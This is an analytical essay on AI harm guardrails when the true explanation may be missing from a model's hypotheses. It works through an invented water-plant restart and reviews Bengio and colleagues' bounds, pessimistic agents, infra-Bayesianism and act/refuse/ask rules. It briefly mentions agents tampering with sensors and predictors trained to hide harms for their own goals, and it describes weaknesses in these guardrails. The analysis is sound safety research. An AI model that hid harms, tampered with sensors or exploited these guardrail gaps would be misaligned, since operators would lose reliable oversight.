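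A catch-all for unlisted causes doesn't cover unforeseen harms from the listed ones. Each listed cause is also a broad description, and a restart could do harm in an unforeseen way even if the cause is a memory leak. Because a leak is so probable, even an extra 0.5% chance of harm given a leak would add 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.005, or 0.0044, to the estimate. That would put the estimate above the threshold even if h were zero.

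### When the value may be indeterminate

DiGiovanni accepts that a person can write down a number for the catch-all but doubts that the evidence always supports one number over another. His argument concerns *impartial altruists*, who want to choose whatever is best for everyone, however distant in space or time. He proposes evaluating an action under every reasonable way of filling in the details and keeping all the resulting expected values. One action is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every way of filling in the details. Otherwise the two are incomparable, unless they tie exactly in every case.

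DiGiovanni applies this to research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. He gives ranges for how much the research changes the probability of several long-run futures, and for how good each future would be. Two of his cases differ only in the value of a future controlled by relatively benevolent humans. The research has a net value of +0.0058 when that future is valued at 2.0, and −0.0122 when it is valued at 0.2. He says openly that he made the numbers up, and argues that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges.

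DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, rejects the reply that unknown benefits and harms cancel out on average, leaving only the effects we can estimate. He argues that not knowing the direction of an effect doesn't make the possibilities symmetric, and that discovering a new way for an action to backfire should affect what we expect of the possibilities we still haven't discovered. The plant's record supports him, because six harmful surprises in 60 are a reason to expect more, and nothing guarantees that pleasant surprises will balance them.

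*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, an essay from 2026, objects that a number can be hard to find without being indeterminate, since there may be a best-supported value even if nobody knows how to reach it. The essay also proposes that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good invisible ones, and gives nuclear war as an example of the same pattern with bad effects. A commenter asked why anyone should trust this judgment over that of an equally sincere person who reached the opposite one. The author replied that sceptics can raise the same objection to any belief, including the belief that the future will resemble the past.

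That may be enough to justify holding a belief, but it is less helpful to the operator of a guardrail. One engineer could sincerely judge h to be 0.15 and another 0.25, and the restart would pass at the first value but fail at the second. Even if a best-supported value exists, the operator cannot tell which engineer is closer to it without more evidence.

Another approach, called *bracketing*, is to set aside whatever we can't compare and decide based on the rest. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) describes a bottom-up version, which leaves out the people for whom it is indeterminate which option is better. This doesn't suit the water plant, because customers drink the same water. If the comparison between restarting and waiting is indeterminate for one of them, it is probably indeterminate for all, and the method would then leave everyone out. Setting aside the catch-all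 instead would bring back the estimate of 0.00104, which the reserve was meant to correct.

DiGiovanni doesn't think his argument paralyses everyday decisions. People understand local problems better and have a record of solving them, so their choices usually don't depend on arbitrary details. Steele and Stefánsson allow imprecise probabilities but would be very surprised if rationality required them. So the two sides are closer on a case like the water plant than on the far future.

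Still, DiGiovanni's test for incomparability is whether the verdict changes with arbitrary choices about the details, and this can happen with a local decision. The restart, for example, passes with a one-sided limit and fails with a two-sided one. More records could settle the matter. If the plant pooled its file with a similar plant's and found 12 harmful cases in 120 first occurrences, the two-sided upper limit would fall to about 0.17, and the restart would pass with either limit. When an AI agent proposes something that nobody has tried before, there are no such records to pool, and its operators may have to work with a range for h that stays wide.

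## Safety bounds that assume the true explanation is on the list

When people cannot agree on how harmful an action is on average, a guardrail can use an upper bound on the probability of harm instead. It finds the most pessimistic explanation that is still plausible and blocks the action if harm is too probable under that explanation. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues proved that such a bound holds with high probability. Their proofs assume *realizability*, which means that the true explanation is among the hypotheses with a prior probability above zero.

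### The most pessimistic plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues introduce the idea with a committee whose members each have a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote with equal weight, the others can outvote the one who correctly foresees harm. If the committee instead adopts the highest harm probability that any member gives, its figure can't be lower than the true one, but only because the member who is right is on the committee.

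Some theories are much less plausible than others, so the guardrail uses only a *plausible set*. It ranks the theories from most to least probable given the data. A theory belongs to the set if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all the theories ranked above it. A smaller α lets in more theories.

In the invented water plant example, the memory leak (0.90) is always in the set. The network fault has 0.09 of the 0.99 probability it shares with the leak, or about 9%, and the corrupted settings have 0.01 of the total probability of 1, or 1%. With α = 0.05, the set contains the leak and the network fault, and the bound is the higher of their harm probabilities, 0.005. With α = 0.005, the set also includes the corrupted settings, and the bound rises to 0.05. The probability-weighted average harm probability over the three causes was only 0.00104.

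### Two propositions

Proposition 4.2 limits how far the data can mislead the reasoner about the true theory. For any δ above zero, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(true theory | data so far) ≥ δ × P(true theory), at every point in time

Suppose corrupted settings are the true cause and start with a probability of 0.01. With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that their probability never falls below 0.0005, however many log entries arrive.

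Proposition 4.5 turns this into a safety bound. If α < δ × P(true theory), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every point in time and for every proposed action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest harm probability in the plausible set

The second proposition follows from the first. If the true theory's probability never falls below α, the theory never leaves the plausible set, so the highest figure in that set is at least as high as the true theory's own.

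The right α depends on the prior of the true theory, which nobody knows. If the settings are corrupted, the engineers would need an α below 0.0005 to be 95% sure that the bound holds. With α = 0.05, the proposition guarantees nothing in that case, even though corrupted settings are on the list.

The bound has an advantage when the data can't separate two theories. Suppose one theory predicts when the water will be bad and another predicts when the sensors will report bad water. Their predictions match as long as the sensors work, so their relative probabilities don't change. If both theories were on the list to begin with, a small enough α keeps both in the set, and the guardrail can then block an agent that is about to tamper with the sensors.

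### Why the true theory keeps its probability

To prove Proposition 4.2, Bengio and colleagues show that the reciprocal of the true theory's probability never rises on average, although it does rise when the data make the true theory look less probable.

For example, suppose the true hypothesis and one rival each have a probability of 0.5. An alarm sounds 80% of the time under the true hypothesis and 40% of the time under the rival. The reciprocal of the true hypothesis's probability starts at 2. If the alarm sounds, that probability rises to 2/3 and its reciprocal falls to 1.5. If the alarm stays silent, the probability falls to 1/4 and its reciprocal rises to 4. The alarm actually sounds 80% of the time, so the average reciprocal is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2, the same as the starting value.

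A *supermartingale* is a quantity that never rises on average. In 1939, Jean Ville published an inequality showing that the chance of a positive supermartingale ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal of the true theory's probability to a share price. If the chance were any greater, you could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it at that level. When the reciprocal reaches 1/δ times its starting value, the true theory's probability has fallen to δ times its prior.

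The argument requires a positive prior on the truth. If that prior is zero, its reciprocal is infinite before any data arrive, and Proposition 4.5 would require an α below zero. The averaging step also requires the truth to be on the list. In the example, the reasoner uses 80% to update, and we use 80% to work out how often the alarm sounds. The two figures match only because the hypothesis is true.

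Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for observations that are independent draws from a fixed distribution. With enough data, it is then safe to check only the theory with the highest product of probability and harm probability. For the plant, that theory is corrupted settings, which has a probability of 0.01 and a harm probability of 0.05, so the bound is 0.05. The result doesn't specify how much data is enough, and independence is unrealistic when an agent's actions affect its later observations.

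### When the truth has a prior of zero

An example in the paper's appendix shows that without realizability, the posterior may never settle. A coin is fair, but the prior allows only two possibilities, that it favours heads or that it favours tails by the same amount. The probability of each hypothesis comes arbitrarily close to one and arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often.

Suppose a reasoner flips a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 60% or that it is 40%. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 100 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, which gives odds of about 58 to 1 for one hypothesis over the other. After 10,000 flips, they typically differ by about 100, and the odds are about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. More data makes the reasoner more confident in one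 of the two wrong hypotheses.

If some listed theories predict the data better than the rest, the posterior settles on those, at least for independent observations. But a theory can predict the data well and still be wrong about harm. For example, an unlisted fault in the plant might slow the software exactly as a memory leak would, so the memory-leak theory would predict the data well until someone restarted the software.

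### An experiment that always lists the truth

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and learns from the rewards. Each of the ten arms has some subset of ten features. Each feature has a hidden weight of 0 or 1, and an arm's average reward is the number of features it has with weight 1. Random noise is added to every reward. If a reward exceeds a limit, set at roughly the average reward of the best arm, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent favours arms it expects to give high rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety.

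The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 choices each at various harm thresholds. They compared four guardrails, each of which rejects an arm if its harm figure exceeds the threshold.

| Guardrail | Harm figure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating | Harm under the true weights | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Posterior predictive | Average over all possible weights | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds, and generally less reward than cheating |
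| Proposition 4.5 | Highest harm in the plausible set | Rejects almost everything when α is near 0, and explodes often when α is near 1 |
| Independent-data bound | Harm under the theory with the highest product | About as cautious as Proposition 4.5 with a low α |

Even the cheating guardrail did badly at a threshold of 0.1, because a 10% risk on each of 25 choices compounds to a 93% chance of an explosion. With a mid-range α, the guardrail from Proposition 4.5 did slightly better than simple averaging in some cases and slightly worse in others.

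That α is far outside the range that the proposition covers. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of weights with equal priors, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005, and there is no guarantee above 1/1,024. In practice, when α was large, the bound was at least as high as the true harm probability much more often than the theory guarantees. But a large α usually gave too low a bound for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, which are the most important ones for a guardrail to catch.

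The simulation drew the hidden weights from the same 1,024 possibilities that the prior covered, so the true explanation was on the list in every episode. We therefore can't learn from the results what happens when the true explanation is missing. The researchers could test that case by making an arm explode for a reason that no set of weights can express, such as wear after five uses.

### Adding the catch-all as one more theory

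One possible fix is to add the catch-all to the list of theories. Bengio and colleagues don't consider this, so the derivation here is my own, and it uses the invented figures for the plant.

If the catch-all gets a reserve of 0.02 and we assume the worst case, h = 1, the probabilities of the listed causes shrink to 0.882, 0.0882 and 0.0098. The catch-all then ranks third, between the network fault and the corrupted settings. The top three explanations have a total probability of 0.9902, and the catch-all's 0.02 is about 2% of that.

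| Cut-off α | Bound from the three listed causes | Bound with the catch-all added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.015 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 |

The catch-all either has no effect on the bound or raises it to 1, depending on α. With α = 0.05, it falls outside the plausible set, so the bound stays at 0.005. This equals the plant's threshold, so the guardrail blocks the restart but would allow a slightly safer action. With α = 0.005, the catch-all is in the set, and the bound is 1 for every action. Doubling the reserve to 0.04 changes neither result, whereas in the averaging formula a larger reserve raises the estimate gradually.

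Proposition 4.5 doesn't help the engineers choose between the two settings. If we treat the catch-all as a theory with a prior of 0.02, the proposition requires an α below δ × 0.02. The catch-all is then in the plausible set from the start, and the bound of 1 is true but useless. A lower h would give a more useful bound, but the engineers would have to justify that h some other way.

The proof doesn't carry over either, because the catch-all has no likelihood. Suppose we replace the true hypothesis in the alarm example with the catch-all and guess that its alarm probability is 0.8, but the real, unlisted cause sounds the alarm only 40% of the time. After one observation, the reciprocal of the catch-all's probability rises from 2 to an average of 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 4 = 3, so the evidence tends to count against the catch-all even though it is true.

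A made-up likelihood for the catch-all does no such damage if the truth is on the list. As long as the catch-all's probabilities for all possible observations add up to no more than 1, the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability still never rises on average. The only drawback is that each listed theory's prior is 2% smaller, so α has to be 2% smaller too.

I think it is better to keep the catch-all out of the plausible set and account for it separately, as the averaging formula does. With α = 0.05 and the plant's record of h = 0.10, the formula gives 0.98 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0069. The first term comes from a bound that assumes the list is complete, and the second allows for the chance that it isn't.

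### Safety relative to the posterior

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address a different danger. They ask whether training could produce a predictor that hides harms in pursuit of a goal of its own. They call a predictor dangerous if releasing its predictions through the guardrail raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with withholding all of them. Their main theorem is

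P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Before training begins, dangerous predictors make up some share of the predictors at each level of training error, and R is the largest of these shares. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because a harmful plan needs many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot can do severe harm only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 errors occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

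This argument does not cover missing explanations. The theorem measures harm with the Bayesian posterior itself, so if the posterior omits a hazard, a predictor that also omits it counts as safe. One unlisted fault could make the guardrail wrong about all 10,000 messages, without any coordination by the predictor.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards, and that honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power are outside the paper's scope. Anyone using the system would have to check or assume separately that a guardrail using the exact posterior is safe enough.

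The paper also keeps the realizability assumption by requiring at least one causal model to be correct. It defends this on the grounds that the models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model. But a correct model can be expressible and still have a tiny prior. Because the design favours short theories, a correct model 1,000 bits long could have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and the bound from the 2024 paper would need an even smaller α. With α that small, the plausible set would probably include contrived theories under which harmless actions are disastrous. The earlier paper lists this kind of excessive caution as an open problem.

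Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a reason to doubt that the true explanation can be on the list. They argue that realizability works only if the learner can represent more than its environment contains, which fails when the environment includes other agents as capable as the learner. Suppose two players each try to learn the other's strategy and assume that it belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns well against everything in the class may lie outside the class, in which case at least one player's assumption is false.

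A guardrail is in a similar position, because the AI agent it supervises may be at least as complex as the guardrail. The defence that code can express any model concerns what someone could write down in principle, whereas Kosoy and Pathak are concerned with what a real learner can represent. Their question seems to me more important for a system that has to run on real computers.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

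*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent meant to avoid kinds of failure its designers can't describe. At each step, the agent collects its most probable models of the world until their combined posterior probability reaches β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. If the worst-case reward is zero for every plan, the agent lets a mentor decide, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. It also sometimes defers when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

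Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened before. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time without the mentor is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior of the true model. In the proof, the agent's list also contains a twin of the true model, which makes identical predictions until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. The twin's prior is c times the true model's. Evidence gathered before E cannot change this ratio, because the two models have made the same predictions. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models that the agent considers, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero.

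The agent doesn't need to know that E is harmful. If nobody has restarted the plant's new control software before, some model predicts disaster from the first restart, so the agent leaves it to an engineer. If the engineer restarts the software and nothing bad follows, that rules the model out. But the agent has to be extremely pessimistic. If w and c are both 0.01, β must be above 0.999995 to get the probability below 5%.

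The bound also assumes that the truth is on the list, since it is useless when w is zero. Part of the protection survives without that assumption, although Cohen and Hutter don't argue this. The ratio of a twin's probability to its original's stays the same whether or not the original is true. If the plant's agent has three models, each with a twin at 1% of its prior, then one of the three always has nearly a third of the probability or more. With β above 0.997, the agent therefore keeps considering at least one twin, provided the observations aren't impossible under every model.

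This works only for an event that someone has built twins for, such as the first restart of new software. Cohen and Hutter cover events that nobody has named by including every model up to some level of computational complexity, which makes their agent impractical to run. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. Both results assume that the true model is on the list, and if it isn't, the agent might never stop asking.

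The guardrails draw on several of these ideas. Michael Cohen co-wrote both the 2024 and 2026 papers, and the 2024 paper suggests using a mentor to limit excessive caution. In the 2026 design, the system can withhold a prediction and fall back on a safe policy, which serves part of the mentor's purpose. Both papers still rely on the realizability assumption.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

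*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor set out in 2020, redefines a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions, like the ε-contaminated class. A hypothesis can therefore specify some features of the world and leave the rest open, and it is true if the world matches the part it specifies. The agent chooses the action with the best worst-case result.

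The truth still has to be on the list, but a true hypothesis is easier to write down if it doesn't have to cover everything. For example, the engineers might defend the claim that a restart under manual pump control has at most a 2% chance of spoiling the water, whatever is slowing the software. They could test that claim on the pumps and valves without knowing every possible software fault. If they raised the limit to 100%, the hypothesis could not be false, but the guarantee would be worthless because its worst case would be certain harm. The 2024 guardrail paper lists bounds based on partial explanations among its open problems, which suggests a similar direction.

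Infra-Bayesian agents also update differently. In an example with invented rewards, an agent has two models, each with a 50% chance that an alarm will sound. If it sounds, the agent must choose between actions X and Y.

| Situation | Reward under model 1 | Reward under model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No alarm | 0 | 1 |
| Alarm, then X | 1 | 0 |
| Alarm, then Y | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Before anything happens, planning to choose X has an average reward of 0.5 under both models. Planning to choose Y averages 0.2 under model 1 and 0.7 under model 2, so X has the better worst case. But once the alarm sounds, an agent that considers only the remaining rewards will switch to Y, because X could now earn nothing. The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this reversal by carrying forward the reward that each model would have given without the alarm.

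For a harm guardrail, this consistency has both a benefit and a drawback. Once the alarm sounds, the reward for staying silent is no longer available, and X may still turn out badly. An operator who wants a limit on the danger after that point might reasonably prefer Y.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. It handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. Its worst-case losses were lower than those of standard learning agents in an environment where the agents had no basis for assigning some of the probabilities. When every hypothesis contains only one distribution, it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

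*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies how fast such agents can learn. It introduced a bandit problem in which each arm has an unknown set of possible distributions and an adversary picks one from the set in every round. The learner's *regret* is how far its total reward falls short of the best worst-case reward available to someone who knew the true hypothesis. For a large class of these problems, regret grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves the average shortfall per round.

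Kosoy and Pathak found a special case, with linear rewards and constraints, in which a learner achieves nearly this rate with a practical amount of computation. They also showed that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for them unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. A harm estimator for a real plant would probably have to handle a much more general case.

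A regret bound also allows the learner to make mistakes while it learns. That is acceptable if the losses are small and there are many rounds, but the plant could do serious harm in the first round. Such a learner would still need something like Cohen and Hutter's mentor for its early decisions.

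## Deciding to act, refuse or ask

A guardrail has to turn an estimate of harm into a decision, even when the estimate is a range. For the invented water plant, a reserve of 0.02 and the record of past surprises give a probability of harm from a restart of 0.0030, with a range of 0.0018 to 0.0051. If h, the probability of harm when the cause is unlisted, could be anything from 0 to 1, the range widens to 0.0010 to 0.021. The threshold of 0.005 lies inside both ranges, so the verdict depends on the decision rule as well as the evidence.

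### Five rules and one restart

In the table, P is the averaged estimate, P_low and P_high are the ends of the range, T is the threshold, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose also that badly treated water would cost the plant $10 million and that refusing the restart would cost $50,000 in extra staff time (invented figures).

| Rule | Act if | Figures for the restart (invented) | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
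| Average | P < T | 0.0030 against 0.005 | Act |
| Worst case, h from the record | P_high < T | 0.0051 against 0.005 | Refuse |
| Worst case, h from 0 to 1 | P_high < T | 0.021 against 0.005 | Refuse |
| Hurwicz with w = 0.5, h from the record | w × P_high + (1 − w) × P_low < T | 0.0034 against 0.005 | Act |
| Hurwicz with w = 0.5, h from 0 to 1 | w × P_high + (1 − w) × P_low < T | 0.011 against 0.005 | Refuse |
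| Expected cost, refusal costs $50,000 | P × loss < cost of refusing | $30,200 against $50,000 | Act |
| Expected cost, refusal costs $20,000 | P × loss < cost of refusing | $30,200 against $20,000 | Refuse |
| Ask if the verdict changes within the range | P_high < T (refuse if P_low ≥ T, otherwise ask) | 0.0018 to 0.0051 | Ask |

The worst-case rule gives the most protection for a given range, but it can lead to odd choices. In *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) considers six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies somewhere between 28% and 70%. The rule recommends a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. Yet whatever the probability of heads is, one of the other bets has a higher expected payoff, so nobody with a definite opinion about the coin would choose the recommended one. The 2024 bound from Bengio and colleagues is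 also a worst-case rule, but it covers only the listed theories.

Leonid Hurwicz proposed his mixture in 1951 for people who can't assign probabilities at all. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that his original score takes a weighted average of an option's best and worst outcomes. Almost any action could end in harm or in no harm, so that score is the same for almost every action and is no use to a guardrail. The table therefore applies the weight to the ends of the probability range.

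Arrow and Hurwicz, in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (online 2011), looked for conditions that characterize complete ignorance. The 2020 essay gives a simplified proof that anyone who accepts four plausible conditions of this kind must ignore everything between the best and worst outcomes. Suppose one option yields 0, 0 and 1 in three possible worlds and another yields 0, 1 and 1. Under these conditions, the two options are equally good, even though the second is never worse and sometimes better. A commenter on the essay reasonably concluded that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh the middle cases.

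The weight w is also hard to justify. When h can be anything from 0 to 1, the Hurwicz score for the restart is 0.0010 + 0.02w, which is the averaged formula with w in place of h. Choosing w is therefore the same as choosing h, except that the operator can no longer use the plant's record as a guide.

### The price hidden in a threshold

A threshold on the average probability of harm implies a cost for refusing. If harm costs $10 million, a threshold of 0.005 minimizes the expected cost only if refusing costs $50,000, which makes one harmful restart as bad as 200 refusals. An operator who thinks a refusal costs less than that should lower the threshold.

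The classic version of this reasoning is Chow's rule, from 1970, for a classifier that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two labels. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and c for declining, the classifier should answer "positive" when the probability of a positive is above 1 − c, "negative" when it is below c, and decline in between. With c = 0.005, a harm classifier would label an action safe if the probability of harm is below 0.005, label it harmful if the probability is above 0.995, and leave everything in between to a person.

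Under this rule, the classifier only has to determine which of the three intervals the probability falls in, just as the engineers only have to determine whether h is above or below its break-even value.

The penalty for declining can also vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x), where x is the case. Refusing a restart does little harm when the plant has a full tank of treated water, but a lot when the tank is nearly empty on a hot day. A guardrail with one fixed threshold doesn't account for this difference.

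### What a question is worth

Asking is worthwhile when the answer could change the decision and the improvement is worth more than the question costs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this standard idea to AI agents. Let V be the expected value of the best available action, given what the agent believes now. The value of a question is

sum over all answers of P(answer) × V(after that answer) − V(now)

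The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value is greater than the cost of asking, and otherwise it acts.

Suppose an engineer could tell for certain whether the cause of the slow software is on the list. Without asking, the plant restarts at an expected cost of $30,200. If the cause is on the list (98%), the plant still restarts, and the expected cost falls to $10,400. If it isn't (2%), the plant refuses and pays $50,000 instead of facing an expected loss of $1 million (taking h as 0.10). The average expected cost after asking is about $11,200, so the answer is worth $19,000.

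| Question, answered perfectly (invented figures) | Value of the answer |
| --- | --- |
| Is the cause missing from the list? | $19,000 |
| Are the stored pump settings corrupted? | $4,400 |
| What is h, if the record limits it to between 0.038 and 0.205? | At most $440 |
| What is h, if it could be anything from 0 to 1? | At most $16,000 |

The last two rows keep the average value of h at 0.10. In both, the verdict changes within the range, but the third question is worth very little. Even at the top of the record's range, a restart has an expected cost of $51,200, barely more than a refusal. So when the verdict changes within the range, the operator has a reason to consider asking, but still has to check how much the wrong verdict would cost.

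An engineer who recognizes an unlisted cause 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm gives an answer worth $15,200. If the engineer recognizes one only 10% of the time, the answer is worth $1,900, so the plant shouldn't pay $2,000 for an afternoon of the engineer's time. If the first engineer also reports an unlisted cause in 5% of the cases where the cause is on the list, the needless refusals reduce the value to about $13,300.

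Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. They compared it with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold, among other methods. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One experiment mixed animal guesses worth 1 point with diagnoses worth 10. Confidence thresholds don't account for that difference in stakes, and the best of them scored 11.49, while their method scored 14.14.

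These agents worked from complete lists of 100 animals or 15 diseases. If the list leaves out the truth and the agent keeps no reserve, the same formula gives the question "could it be something else?" a value of zero. In the plant example, the $19,000 question would drop out of the table, and even an agent that calculated perfectly would never ask it. A reserve too small to block any action can still make the question worth asking.

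### Asking the wrong things

Agents that can ask questions often choose poor ones. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning staff, and withheld facts that only a human operator knew. They measured each fact's importance by its *regret*, the loss that even the safest plan could incur if the planner didn't know whether the fact was true. The regret is zero if the same plan is best either way.

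Not knowing an important-sounding fact causes no regret if the fact wouldn't change the best choice. In a task about blending candy, the true price of maltose changed the best blend, but the true price of glucose syrup only lowered the best possible profit, so there was no reason to ask about it. Similarly, discovering that a plant's pumps are in worse condition than anyone thought doesn't help an engineer choose between restarting and waiting if their condition makes both options more dangerous by the same amount.

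Tang and colleagues paired each important fact with a similar one that didn't affect the plan. Four leading models uncovered 39–52% of the important facts and 32–41% of the unimportant ones. Between 58% and 98% of the models' initial plans were unworkable, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start. Most of the unworkable plans therefore resulted from missing information rather than poor planning.

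After an agent proposed a bad plan, 43% of human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from a standard simulated user. If the plant's engineers knew the unlisted cause but failed to mention it 43% of the time, the value of asking them would fall from $19,000 to about $10,800.

The benchmark's operators also answered only questions about a specific object, so asking "any other constraints?" revealed nothing. This rule stopped agents from collecting every fact with one question. But an agent needs a general question like that when the cause is something it hasn't thought of, so these results don't show how well agents would do if they could ask one.

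A question also costs more when several agents share one person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search records, continue with other work or wait for an answer. If the records contain the answer with probability p and each search finds an existing answer with probability s, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

p × s × (1 − s)ᵏ / [1 − p + p × (1 − s)ᵏ]

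With p = 0.5 and s = 0.6, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8% chance, so asking soon becomes better than searching again. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that considers each task separately is always optimal, because asking about one task delays the others. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the optimum and 18–31% below that of three common rules. Their model assumes that every answer is correct.

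An agent at the plant should therefore count the delay to other agents' questions as a reason against asking. If ten agents refer doubtful actions to one engineer, a trivial question could delay one that would have revealed an unlisted fault.

### Blocking by a rise in log-odds

All the rules in the first table except expected cost compare the restart with a fixed threshold. Bengio and colleagues (2026) instead compare acting with abstaining. Their guardrail estimates the *log-odds* of harm, which is ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, if the system releases a particular prediction and if it withholds it, with the system's other behaviour unchanged. It withholds the prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set amount α. The same rule can apply to actions, so that harm that would probably have happened anyway doesn't count against an action.

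When probabilities are small, the rise in log-odds from one to another is roughly the logarithm of their ratio. If that rise is capped at α = 0.2, an action may raise the odds of harm by up to about 22%. A proportional limit like this can give strange results when the absolute increase in risk is what matters.

| Harm if the system acts | Harm if it abstains | Added probability | Rise in log-odds | Verdict with α = 0.2 |
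| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.000009 | 2.30 | Block |
| 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.41 | Block |
| 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.12 | Allow |

The only action that the guardrail allows is the one that adds the most harm.

A catch-all makes this worse if acting and abstaining share it. (Bengio and colleagues don't discuss this effect, and the derivation is the present author's own.) Write a for the probability of harm from acting under the listed explanations and b for the probability of harm from abstaining. With the same reserve r and the same h for both, the ratio of the two probabilities changes from a / b to

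(a + k) / (b + k), where k = r × h / (1 − r)

If a is greater than b, adding the same positive k to both brings the ratio a/b closer to one, so the log-odds rise by less.

| Catch-all (invented) | Harm if the system acts | Harm if it abstains | Rise in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0030 | 0.0020 | 0.41 |
| r = 0.02, h = 0.1 for both | 0.0049 | 0.0040 | 0.22 |
| r = 0.02, h = 0.5 for both | 0.0129 | 0.0120 | 0.08 |
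| r = 0.02, h = 1 for both | 0.0229 | 0.0220 | 0.04 |
| r = 0.02, h = 0.5 for acting and 0.1 for abstaining | 0.0129 | 0.0040 | 1.19 |

With α = 0.2, the guardrail blocks the action if there is no catch-all but allows it if both options have one with h = 0.5. The more dangerous the operator assumes the unlisted causes to be, the more the guardrail allows, so an operator who added the catch-all out of caution would make the guardrail less strict.

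If an unlisted danger threatens the plant equally whether or not the action is taken, the probability of harm that the action adds hardly changes, falling from 0.001 to 0.00098. The action does make a smaller proportional difference to the risk, which one could cite to defend the result, but about as many people would drink bad water because of the action.

One remedy, shown in the last row, is to estimate h separately for acting and abstaining. The reserve then makes the guardrail stricter if the ratio of the two h values exceeds the ratio of the listed probabilities, which is 1.5 here. An operator could also keep an absolute limit on harm alongside the log-odds rule. If even abstaining exceeded that limit, the system would have to call a person.

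### Blocking everything, or cancelling out

Fixed thresholds have the opposite problem. With h = 1, a reserve larger than the threshold blocks every action, and a lower h may not prevent this. For example, with a reserve of 0.02 and h = 0.25, the catch-all alone reaches the threshold of 0.005.

Comparing options avoids this paralysis, since the guardrail can always choose the less dangerous one, but the reserve may then cancel out. Suppose the average harm over the listed causes is 0.0020 for waiting and 0.00104 for the restart. Both have a reserve of 0.02, and h could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall average harm then ranges from 0.0010 to 0.0210 for the restart and from 0.0020 to 0.0220 for waiting.

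Troffaes describes two ways to compare such options. *Interval dominance* rejects an option only if its best case is worse than another option's worst case. The ranges for restarting the plant and for waiting overlap almost completely, so this rule rejects neither. *Maximality* rejects an option if another is better under every distribution in the set. If h has the same value for both options, the restart is safer by 0.00094 whatever that value is, so maximality rejects waiting and the reserve does not affect the choice.

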